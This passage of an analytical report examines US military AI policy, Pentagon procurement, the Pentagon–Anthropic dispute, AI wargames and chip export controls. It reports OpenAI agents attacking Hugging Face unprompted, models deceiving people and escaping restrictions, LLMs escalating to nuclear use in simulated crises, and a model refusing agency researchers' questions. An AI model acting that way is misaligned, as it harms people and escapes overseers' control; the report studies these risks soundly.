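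In a paragraph about learning speed, Hegseth writes that the risks of slowness outweigh those of imperfect alignment. He doesn't estimate either risk or distinguish a chatbot that drafts letters from a program that proposes targets. He then orders officials to measure how fast each project deploys, how much people use AI systems, and how much the systems help with missions. Future funding will depend mainly on usage and help with missions. He doesn't ask for a count of errors or accidents, so a project leader who withdraws a faulty program for two months will look worse than one who leaves it running, unless the faults show up in the missions.

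The memorandum also changes the meaning of "responsible AI", which the department used to define as a set of checks throughout a system's life. Hegseth now uses the term to mean that models should be free of "ideological tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and free of suppliers' rules that limit lawful military uses. Within 180 days, every new contract for AI services was to permit "any lawful use". These requirements concern what a model will refuse to do and don't help an officer find out whether it works.

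The department has serious reasons for wanting speed. According to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026), its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, thinks it has used too little AI for years. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that the department now treats obstacles such as testing and contracting as "operational risks". Delay can also endanger soldiers. A patrol might drive into an ambush that software still awaiting approval would have spotted. Hegseth adds that commercial models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day", so a force that takes two years to approve one may have a less reliable model than it could have had.

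That last argument works well for office tasks, where a clerk can catch mistakes and the newer model usually makes fewer. It is weaker for weapons and targeting, because a model that is better on average can still fail in ways the older one did not, and a 30-day deadline leaves little time to find those new failures.

Specialists in procurement law object that Hegseth assumes any gain in oversight must mean a loss of speed, and the reverse. Every programme used to start with safeguards, which officials can now negotiate away. The "any lawful use" clause makes the government, rather than the supplier, responsible for managing risk. Hegseth also made "model objectivity" a main criterion for purchases without giving contracting officers a way to judge it. Meanwhile, retirements, buyouts and layoffs are reducing the number of staff who would have to decide which waivers are safe. This last objection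 seems to me the most practical, since the safety of waivers depends on the judgement of the people who grant them.

### Who decides how safe is safe enough?

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, by Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, starts from the idea of a risk threshold, the level of danger above which somebody has to act. Engineers can state these thresholds as numbers. On one common scale, a protective system at the lowest level may fail up to 10% of the times it is needed, and one at the highest level no more than 0.01%.

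Much of this method goes back to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on nuclear power. Starr did not oppose the arms race of his day, and he thought President Truman was right to bomb Japan. But he held that in a democracy, engineers should estimate a risk, and elected officials and regulators should decide how much of it the public will bear. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

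Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and their allies now do both jobs, and use the contest with China to justify it. Instead of testing models on a particular military task, the companies and their allies offer scores on general benchmarks and "red-teaming", in which people try to provoke a model into harmful answers. An aviation regulator would never certify "vehicles in general", and a commander can learn little from a high score on puzzles about whether a model can read a radar picture. Khlaaf and Myers West also distinguish alignment from safety, because a program can follow its instructions perfectly and still do unacceptable harm to its surroundings. On this view, Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment leaves out a large part of the danger.

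The article is better evidence of a change in language and procedure than of damage. It gives no example of a weapon that failed because someone lowered a threshold. It also shows that parts of the armed forces resisted. The navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, advised against using commercial language models in operations because of their "inherent security vulnerabilities". The Barrier Removal Board matters partly because it could overrule officials like her if their objections rest on departmental policy rather than law.

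### A parade in Beijing and a factory in Ohio

In September 2025, Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un watched a parade in Beijing that included several models of drone able to fly beside fighter jets without human control. What followed looks like a small arms race. *US, China race to build AI weapons* (Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian, April 2026) reports that Pentagon officials concluded that the American combat drone programme was lagging behind China's and pressed American companies to hurry. In March 2026 Anduril, a Californian weapons start-up, began producing similar-looking drones at a factory outside Columbus, three months ahead of schedule. A defence official told the reporters that the early start was part of an effort to close the gap.

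The parade can explain only a small part of this sequence. The air force had chosen Anduril to develop a drone of this type in April 2024, and the company announced the Ohio factory in January 2025, eight months before the parade. Long-standing worry about China lay behind the programme, but the parade itself could have brought production forward by three months at most. Even that rests on the word of an unnamed official with an interest in showing that the Pentagon had responded, and companies sometimes start production early because the factory is ready.

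A parade is also a poor way to learn what an adversary can do. Spectators can count the drones and measure their wings, but they can't see whether the software would find a target under jamming. Frenkel and colleagues describe Chinese, Russian and American intelligence officers trying to work out who is ahead by watching one another's factories, displays and arms deals, while many of the budgets are classified. The United States misjudged Soviet missiles in the 1950s under much the same conditions.

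Financial incentives would have advanced the programme even without a parade. The Pentagon had requested more than $13 billion for autonomous systems in its budget at the time, and a firm with a new factory wants orders as soon as possible. Suppliers also help to describe the threat. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, told the reporters that Russia, China and the United States were all building AI weapons for deterrence and "mutually assured destruction", the Cold War idea that neither side would attack because both would be destroyed. He may be right, but he has a financial interest in this view because his company sells such weapons.

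Luckey has since gained a more formal role as a co-leader of Project Meridian, a panel on future military technology that Hegseth commissioned on 30 September 2026. The other co-leaders are Elon Musk and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich, and all three serve under Michael. Three watchdog groups sued in November, alleging that the panel breaks a federal law on openness and balanced membership. The case is unresolved, but a judge has ordered the government to preserve records, calling the panel's work "entirely opaque and closed to the public", according to International Business Times UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). MITRE, the non-profit corporation that runs the project, says that participants gain no advantage in winning contracts. Even so, the arrangement makes it harder to tell whether the Pentagon is responding to China or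 to a contractor's sales pitch.

Domestic politics explains other parts of the American push. Hegseth's ban on "ideological tuning" comes from an American argument about diversity programmes, and his reasons for it don't depend on China's drones. In the parade episode, rivalry probably sped up deployment a little, but there is no evidence from the episode that anyone shortened a trial, nor any sign of how Beijing reacted to the American response. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington said that China wants "a prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI, while American officials say that China is developing swarms of dozens of drones that attack without human input.

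### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The order to buy only models open to "any lawful use" soon led to a dispute with Anthropic, a supplier. Its model Claude was the first AI system on the military's classified network, according to *Anthropic says the Pentagon’s supply chain risk label will have less business impact than feared* (Gold, 2026). The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed every lawful use, but Anthropic refused to drop limits on autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of American citizens.

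Talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic collapsed at the end of February 2026. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had reserved for firms linked to adversaries, such as China's Huawei and Russia's Kaspersky. AP's *What to know about the clash between the Pentagon and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the decision ended a contract worth up to $200 million and that OpenAI stepped in to supply the Pentagon instead. Hegseth said at first that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the law only stops contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, and Microsoft's lawyers agreed.

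The department's main argument was about control. A senior official told Gold that the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Commanders do need to know before an operation whether their software will refuse an instruction halfway through. Michael complained that Anthropic's policy preferences were "baked into the model", according to The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk, Citing Policy Conflicts*. Anthropic's supporters answer that its limits help the country compete. In October, former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials told the appeals court that the company's position strengthens America's lead in AI, according to Foretek's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026).

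The courts have split because Hegseth used two different laws. In August a federal court in California threw out one designation as an unconstitutional punishment for speaking in public about AI policy. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains the reasoning. The government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The majority found it reasonable to fear that a refusal during combat could cost lives. It also held that the law does not require the supplier to have hostile intent, though the dissenting judge thought it did. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026),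 the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery, but the judges noted that the company trains the model and could in theory send updates.

As of late November 2026, the exclusion stands. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the administration urged the judges to refuse on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk. He said the company forbids using its software to manage battles or develop weapons, which is much broader than the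 two exceptions Amodei described in March.

The race with China only partly explains this dispute. Hegseth presented the "any lawful use" rule as part of a strategy for winning a race, and the episode is a warning to other suppliers of what may happen if they refuse. But if speed had been his only aim, he would have done better to keep Claude and accept the two limits. It was the only custom AI model deeply integrated into the classified networks, and American forces had reportedly used it in the Maven targeting system during strikes on Iran. Michael said that removing it was "not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop". The department accepted months of disruption to establish who sets the rules. It might answer that one concession would encourage every supplier to set its own limits, which would slow the department down more in the end.

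The effect on safety is uncertain too. A contractual limit on autonomous weapons prevents some dangerous uses of a model, but it doesn't make the model more reliable in its remaining uses. Without the limit, only the government's own rules restrict the dangerous uses, and some of those are non-statutory rules that the Barrier Removal Board can waive.

### How haste could start a war

None of these events has led to a known disaster. The most serious harm people fear from military haste is a war that neither government intended, which could start in several ways.

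New systems fail most often soon after they are introduced. In a 2018 RAND Corporation study of AI and nuclear war, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn called this stage the "break-in period". Engineers haven't yet seen the system in real weather or against a real enemy, and its operators haven't learned when to doubt it. Competition makes the problem worse if it leads a state to field the system before they have this experience, or to rely on it during a crisis because the adversary may have something similar.

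Frequent updates can increase the share of time that military staff spend with software they don't yet understand. Suppose, for illustration, that a planning program makes most of its surprising errors in its first three months of use. A force that replaces its program every two years would spend an eighth of its time in that early period, compared with three quarters if it replaced the program every four months. An update that changes little would carry less risk, but the 30-day rule has this drawback even if every new model is better than the last.

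Speed itself becomes a danger once both sides automate. For example, two navies might each have a defensive system that fires back at any drone that attacks. If one system misclassifies an electrical fault as jamming and shoots down a drone, the other side's system registers an attack and strikes the ship that fired, and the first side's coastal batteries respond. Every machine has followed its instructions, and the exchange may be over before either admiral has understood the first alert. People can stop it only if they can decide faster than the machines exchange fire, but a side that requires human approval before firing fears being hit while it waits.

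Scharre has compared this to stock trading. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, as trading programs reacted to one another. Exchanges now halt trading automatically after a steep fall, but two hostile navies have no common authority that can stop them both. The comparison is limited because fleets fire less often than trading programs sell, and governments have usually left decisions about large attacks to people. It fits best where machines already have to act within seconds, as in missile defence, cyber operations and combat between drones.

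False alarms can also mislead people who do have time to think. On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning bunker near Moscow when a satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. With only minutes to decide, he reported a false alarm, because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and he didn't trust the satellites, which the Soviet Union had only recently brought into service. The satellites had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust.

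People often tell Petrov's story as an argument for keeping a human in charge. But the warning system was also new and still in its break-in period, at a time when Soviet leaders seriously feared an American attack. Petrov's doubts helped because his job allowed him to act on them. An officer whose superiors had told him that hesitation loses wars might have passed the warning up the chain of command. Good software could also have helped by comparing the satellite signal with ground radar and the angle of the sun. AI could make false alarms rarer or harder to question, depending on how much its makers learn about its errors before anyone has to rely on it.

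### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers study how AI might behave in a nuclear crisis by running wargames in which language models play the leaders. In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models run eight imaginary countries, which could negotiate, trade, arm or attack over a series of turns. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes abruptly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises their result: the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and easily swayed by the wording of the scenario. The models used in both experiments are now old.

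Payne, who teaches at King's College London, used three models from 2025: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the two players led imaginary nuclear powers. Every turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options, described in words, that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

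At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of large-scale nuclear attack. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight concessions available.

Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but only Gemini chose it. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through simulated accidents, which Payne had built into the games. With a small probability, the program replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one and told only that model. The opponent saw the action and had to guess whether it was deliberate. About 86% of games included at least one such accident. In one case, GPT-5.2 had chosen a nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited", and the accident turned it into all-out war. When a state escalates that far to make a point, a single accident can lead to all-out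 war.

Twelve of the games had a deadline, and the rest were open-ended. The most important result for haste is that GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold in every game it played with a deadline and in 17% of its open-ended games. Against other models, it lost all four open-ended games and won six of the eight with deadlines. This is a small sample. If deadlines made no difference, there would be about a 3% chance that its six losses in these 12 games against other models included all four open-ended ones. Payne also points out that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, some more desperate than others, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

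He suspects that training on human ratings made GPT-5.2 restrained except when delay means certain defeat. He can't confirm this from outside the company, and other explanations are possible. Whatever the cause, testers who tried the model only in open-ended crises would have judged it cautious, perhaps too cautious, and would not have known how it behaved near a deadline.

The choice of model mattered as much as the time limit. In a scenario about defending an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, a game between Claude and Gemini had escalated to threats of large-scale nuclear attack when it ended after 16 turns. A headquarters that replaces its model every few months could therefore get different advice in a crisis, even if its doctrine and adversary stayed the same.

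### From the game to a real command

Payne says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. In a real headquarters, a model would more likely sort reports, draft options or suggest targets, and officers and lawyers would review its output before any order was given. His games leave those people out, so we can't tell from the results whether they would reject an aggressive proposal or accept it because it arrives quickly, reads well and agrees with what they already fear.

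The games also reward aggression more than most crises do. Every game ended with a winner, and some models were told that "this opportunity may not come again" or that they led a declining power. A model that made a concession would have been playing its part badly. Human players in wargames also take risks that they might avoid if real cities were at stake. So the 95% figure from these games does not measure the chance that an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike.

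Payne also didn't vary how hastily the models were built or tested, so his work can't show that competition between states makes AI more aggressive. It does show that a model's restraint can disappear under time pressure, a fault that ordinary use would not reveal and a hurried trial could easily miss. To find out whether its own planning software has this fault, an armed force would have to test it with its own officers, data and deadlines, and repeat the test each time the supplier changed the model.

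## Does denying an adversary chips and research slow AI down?

An armed force that is well ahead of its adversary has more time for tests like these, and one way to get ahead is to hold the adversary back. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the rules concern chips "critical for military advantage". According to *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critique of the policy in The Cairo Review, the discussion behind the policy was first about anyone misusing advanced AI and then narrowed to slowing China.

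### From fewer chips to later models

Developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) report that today's largest models took more than ten billion times as much computing as the largest of 2010, and that models have improved steadily as computing has grown. A developer with fewer chips has to train a smaller model or spend longer on training.

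If one developer finishes a training run in 90 days with 100,000 chips, a competitor with 25,000 of the same chips would need 360 days for the same run. The competitor would finish nine months later even if both started on the same day with the same methods.

Chips also limit how much a developer can use a finished model. Since late 2024, many models have "reasoned" at length before answering, which takes more computing for every question. A developer short of chips must choose between serving its users and training its next model. Denial can therefore slow deployment as well as development, but mainly for large models in data centres. A drone can recognise trucks using a small program on a modest chip, so the controls probably do little to slow the race to field autonomous weapons.

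The delay shrinks if the second developer can make up for the chips it lacks. If the one in the example discovers a method that halves the computing it needs, it finishes in 180 days and is only three months behind. It might also rent chips abroad, buy smuggled ones, or train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation.

Pruet and colleagues leave open whether computing will become a decisive resource for national power. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, told them that AI's effect on armed forces depends mostly on "the assimilation process", meaning how well they absorb it. If he is right, an army well trained to use the second-best model could outperform one that has the best model but doesn't know how to use it.

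### Four years of changing rules

American officials have repeatedly had to close gaps in the controls. In October 2023 they changed the technical test for restricted chips and extended license requirements to 43 countries, because Chinese buyers could order through third countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. In December 2024 they also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip, and more chipmaking equipment, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls* (2024).

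A year later, President Trump relaxed the rules for Nvidia's H200, a powerful but not top-of-the-line chip. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), officials have judged applications case by case since January 2026 instead of presuming refusal. Shipments to China can't exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, a laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the government charges a 25% tariff as they pass through the country.

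The Chinese government then kept most of the chips out itself. By May the United States had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that the companies had pulled back from buying after guidance from Beijing. Chinese officials reportedly feared that chips routed through the United States might contain hidden vulnerabilities. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reports that deliveries were still negligible in July. The first chips reached the mainland in August, but each company had to keep most of its allowance elsewhere, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, which puts the allowance at up to 100,000 chips.

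American controls can't explain all of China's shortage of Nvidia chips in 2026, although they gave Beijing a strong reason to want its own supply. By November, several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 sat in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's approval. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

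The newest American rule concerns renting access to chips. Export law covered chip shipments, and BIS used to advise that selling computing time on chips was a service outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). So a Chinese company could train a model in Malaysia on chips it could not buy at home. An analyst interviewed in January 2025 for ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* said that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Much of the new capacity was for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies.

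On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule restricting remote access to advanced computing, due to take effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will give a company based in China, or in another restricted country, more than a set amount of computing. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule can also apply to chips installed years ago if their owner starts renting them to Chinese customers.

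Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the limit applies to one data centre or to several linked ones. A company could apparently rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected centres. That would help it serve a model to users but be awkward for training a large one, because joining the centres for a single run would probably count as linking them. Enforcement also depends on data centres finding out who really owns their customers.

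The rule may not last in its present form. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought existing law was insufficient. The administration is also divided. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the rule, and that Trump suggested the commerce secretary may have held back restrictions on one company to avoid a "blow up" with China. A government that counts on a technological lead to give it time for safety work could later give up that lead in a trade deal.

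### How far behind is China?

Most estimates put Chinese models months behind American ones. In January 2025 Anthropic's Amodei said that the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older, as quoted in OODA Loop's *Anthropic's CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*. Later that year David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, put China three to six months behind. In 2026 the Commerce Department estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best models. The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* reports the last two estimates. It also quotes Clement Delangue, head of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, who said in August that he wouldn't be surprised if Chinese developers led at the frontier by the end of 2027.

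These figures don't form a trend, because they come from different people using different models and tests. Some of the speakers also have a stake in the answer. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and wants strict controls, while Hugging Face benefits from the free models that many Chinese developers publish.

A gap in months between American and Chinese AI usually measures how long ago an American company released a model as capable as a Chinese one. It depends on whether the tests cover general knowledge or a particular skill, such as breaking into computers, and it leaves out models that companies have not released. It also leaves out how many copies of a model each country can run, which is where a shortage of chips should hurt most. Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that the United States has more than five million AI chips. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China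 in 2028* describes the democracies' lead in computing as substantial. China could be eight months behind in the quality of its best model and much further behind in how many soldiers or engineers can use it at once.

Chinese companies have rented chips abroad, and some have evidently bought smuggled ones, though The Straits Times reports that nobody knows how many. This suggests that export controls do hamper them, since they would have little reason to do this if chips made in China were as good and as plentiful. But China has also closed part of the gap while the controls were in force, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, even though it remains behind in making chips. Both can be true if the controls have delayed Chinese developers but other changes have helped them more. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei argued that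 DeepSeek's low costs were to be expected as methods improved, and concluded that the controls mattered even more than before. Measuring the delay would require knowing how good Chinese models would be if the controls had never existed.

Distillation makes the comparison still harder. In September 2026 the US government accused six Chinese companies of using it to copy American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). If copying accounts for much of China's progress, Chinese developers will find it easier to stay close behind than to overtake, because they need a stronger model to copy.

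### Who actually slows down?

Even if the controls slow China, they may not delay the most capable AI, because American companies build the leading models and the controls don't take chips away from them.

They may even leave those companies with more. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, but Nvidia's interim chief executive expects no effect on total revenue because other customers are already waiting, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If she is right, the rule mostly changes who gets the chips. Some of the buyers will be American laboratories, which could then train their next models slightly earlier.

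The United States could still lose from its controls if China retaliates. China's commerce ministry has promised countermeasures against the November rule without naming any. Its obvious option is to restrict rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for precision-guided missiles and drones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that American data centres also depend on many Chinese components. Retaliation might therefore slow American weapons deployment more than American AI development, while American controls slow China's AI development more than its weapons deployment.

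Delaying a developer may or may not make its AI safer. A Chinese developer that waits six months for chips could spend the time looking for faults in its current model or trying to get the chips elsewhere.

### Spending a lead on safety

Supporters of the controls have a better argument about safety. If China is far behind, American developers can slow down and test their models without fear of losing their lead, as the leader can in the Armstrong model.

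Amodei (2026) made this case in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had changed his mind about speed because AI was increasingly building its own successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, which nobody had asked them to do. He thought a more capable swarm might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democracies agree to limit the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with China.

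Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Now that models can deceive people and break into computers, he thinks researchers have something to study, and "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. But he also wants to keep the lead over autocracies "as large as possible, to give us the breathing room we need" (TechRadar, *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*). He therefore asked the US government to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

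The lead seems too short to provide an extra year or two for safety work. If the United States is eight months ahead and halves its rate of progress while China continues at full speed, China draws level after 16 months. In that time the United States makes progress that would otherwise have taken eight months, so it gains eight months for safety work. A different pace would spread the extra time differently, but the total could not exceed the original lead.

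Tighter controls might widen the American lead, which is what Amodei wants. The lead could also last longer if Chinese developers rely heavily on American models and ideas, because they would have less to copy when American companies slow down and would slow down too. American companies could then gain more than eight months, and the case for pacing would depend less on chips.

The leader also has to choose to use the time for safety, and in the leading country each company makes that choice for itself. OpenAI and Anthropic may both be months ahead of China but only weeks apart. If one of them stopped for eight months to test its models, the other would overtake it long before a Chinese company did. Amodei's second step is meant to address this, but he admits that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need the government's support.

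The US government has so far refused to slow AI development. Trump wants to keep China behind, and he called the demands for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could help China pull ahead. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto thinks China is far enough behind for American companies to slow down safely, but a president who believes that winning is everything will see the same lead as a reason to keep going. Under this policy, chip controls could give the United States more time without making its AI any safer.

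Companies have taken smaller steps. Anthropic has given evaluators access, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. This may improve safety without slowing development, since evaluators can find faults while development continues. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi argues in response, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic pushes others to race towards superintelligence by racing towards it itself, even if it also encourages them to copy its precautions.

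In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing down. A company in that position may be sincere and still prefer rules that preserve its lead. This is a good reason to have someone else set the pace, but it doesn't show that the current pace is safe.

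Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he criticizes Amodei for asserting the danger of a Chinese lead without explaining which capabilities China would lead in, for how long, or how a slightly better model would produce military domination. He also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. This matters a great deal for the lead-time argument, because a government that expects such an advantage to be permanent has a strong reason to prevent it.

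China's first reaction was hostile. The state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", and a foreign ministry spokesman said that fearmongering would disrupt efforts to govern AI. China has also been spending heavily to make its own chips and other things AI needs. None of this shows that Chinese developers have cut back on testing because of the controls. But in the Stafford model, a hostile laggard close behind the leader may field a risky system rather than wait, and an eight-month gap could leave China in roughly that position.

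### When slowing only some developers backfires

Export controls on chips slow a country that is behind, whereas a US safety law would slow the leading companies. A law that binds only those companies lets others catch up, and a race is usually riskier when more developers are near the front. The law would do more harm if the developers it slowed were also the most careful, or if fear of China then led the government to repeal it hastily. Export controls have the opposite effect for as long as they work, because they leave fewer developers near the front. But if they drive China to build an independent chip industry, they could create a competitor that later controls cannot reach.

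Slowing AI now can also make it advance faster later. If a rule froze the size of training runs for two years, when developers would otherwise have quadrupled it each year, they could still buy chips and improve their methods. When the rule ended, they could train a model with 16 times as much computing power as the last one, and nobody would have studied a model of intermediate size. A gradual advance would have let testers find some of the new faults while the systems were weaker.

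The chips in Hong Kong are a small real example of stored-up computing. If Beijing let all 600,000 into the mainland at once, companies that had received about 10,000 each could have several times as many. The companies would need buildings and electricity to use the new chips, so their computing power would take a while to increase. Still, a Pentagon analyst who judged China's progress from the chips already in use there would underestimate what it could do a year later.

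A delay helps most when researchers have powerful models to examine and governments can see the danger, as Amodei argues about 2026. A control that caused a year's delay in 2022 but led to a closer race in 2027 would have done more harm than good. A delay also helps less if it slows safety research as much as everything else, though it still gives governments more time to prepare.

### Secrecy and separated laboratories

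Governments and companies also try to keep ideas from an adversary. A laboratory may stop publishing its methods, refuse foreign customers or limit whom it hires. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor in the gap. Chhabra also said that Anthropic had barred companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned from China or other restricted regions. Such measures can force the other side to rediscover what it might otherwise have read or copied.

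However, ideas about capability are hard to keep secret for long, because a successful product shows every competitor that a method works. DeepSeek, for example, quickly followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with its own. A good safety method may be easier to hide, because competitors can't see from the finished product which tests its maker ran or which faults it removed. Secrecy could therefore slow the spread of safety findings more than the spread of capability, the opposite of what a cautious government would want.

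Openness can help adversaries learn from each other's safety failures. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR, an independent evaluator, published an investigation of how OpenAI's agents had behaved, and Amodei urged every leading company to act as if the incident had happened to it. An engineer in Beijing could read the same investigation. If the agents had belonged to a secret military programme, its managers would probably have classified the incident, and the adversary might have built a system with the same fault.

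Amodei argues that other companies can adopt a safety technique once someone has published it. This suggests sharing test methods and accounts of accidents while guarding the models themselves. But a detailed account of how a model escaped its restrictions may help someone attack a similar model, and outsiders often can't check a safety claim without studying the model. Chinese developers have made such checks easier by publishing models that anyone can download and inspect, which also makes the models easier to misuse.

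### What a war over Taiwan would do to chip supply

A war over Taiwan would restrict the supply of chips far more than any export rule. The Taiwanese company TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures the H200 on the island. A blockade or a damaged factory would stop those chips from reaching anyone, including American companies. The shortage would last until factories elsewhere could make enough replacements.

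If a war cut off the supply of Taiwanese chips, AI development at the frontier would slow, because its developers have relied on ever more computing. The United States might lose more new supply than China. China already makes some of its own chips, and although they are worse than Nvidia's, they would become much more valuable if nobody could buy better ones. The American push to keep Nvidia's chips out of China may also weaken China's reasons to keep the peace, because China would lose less in such a war if it had already learned to do without Taiwanese chips.

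The chips already in data centres would keep running if they survived sabotage, so the United States could expand military AI without buying new ones. Suppose its armed forces used 2% of the country's AI computing before the war. The government could raise that to 10% by taking over part of the commercial share. Chatbots would become slower or more expensive, and the development of new general models would slow, but the armed forces would have five times as much computing for planning, intelligence and cyber operations.

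In a war, a commander who expected no better model for a year would have little reason to wait and good reason to field the one he had quickly. Hegseth asked in his memorandum for a wartime attitude to risk even in peacetime. Deployment would speed up while development slowed, and trials of the model would have to compete with the fighting for time and computing power.

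## Do testing, procurement and distrust make military AI safer, or only later?

In peacetime, an armed force's own procedures may delay its AI more than an adversary does. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, argues that a lead of a few months in AI models matters little to soldiers because armed forces take years to turn a new model into an advantage in battle. The site gives no measurements to support this, but the claim fits the slow history of programmes such as the F-35. Whether the delay makes a system safer depends on what people do during it.

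### From the laboratory to the unit

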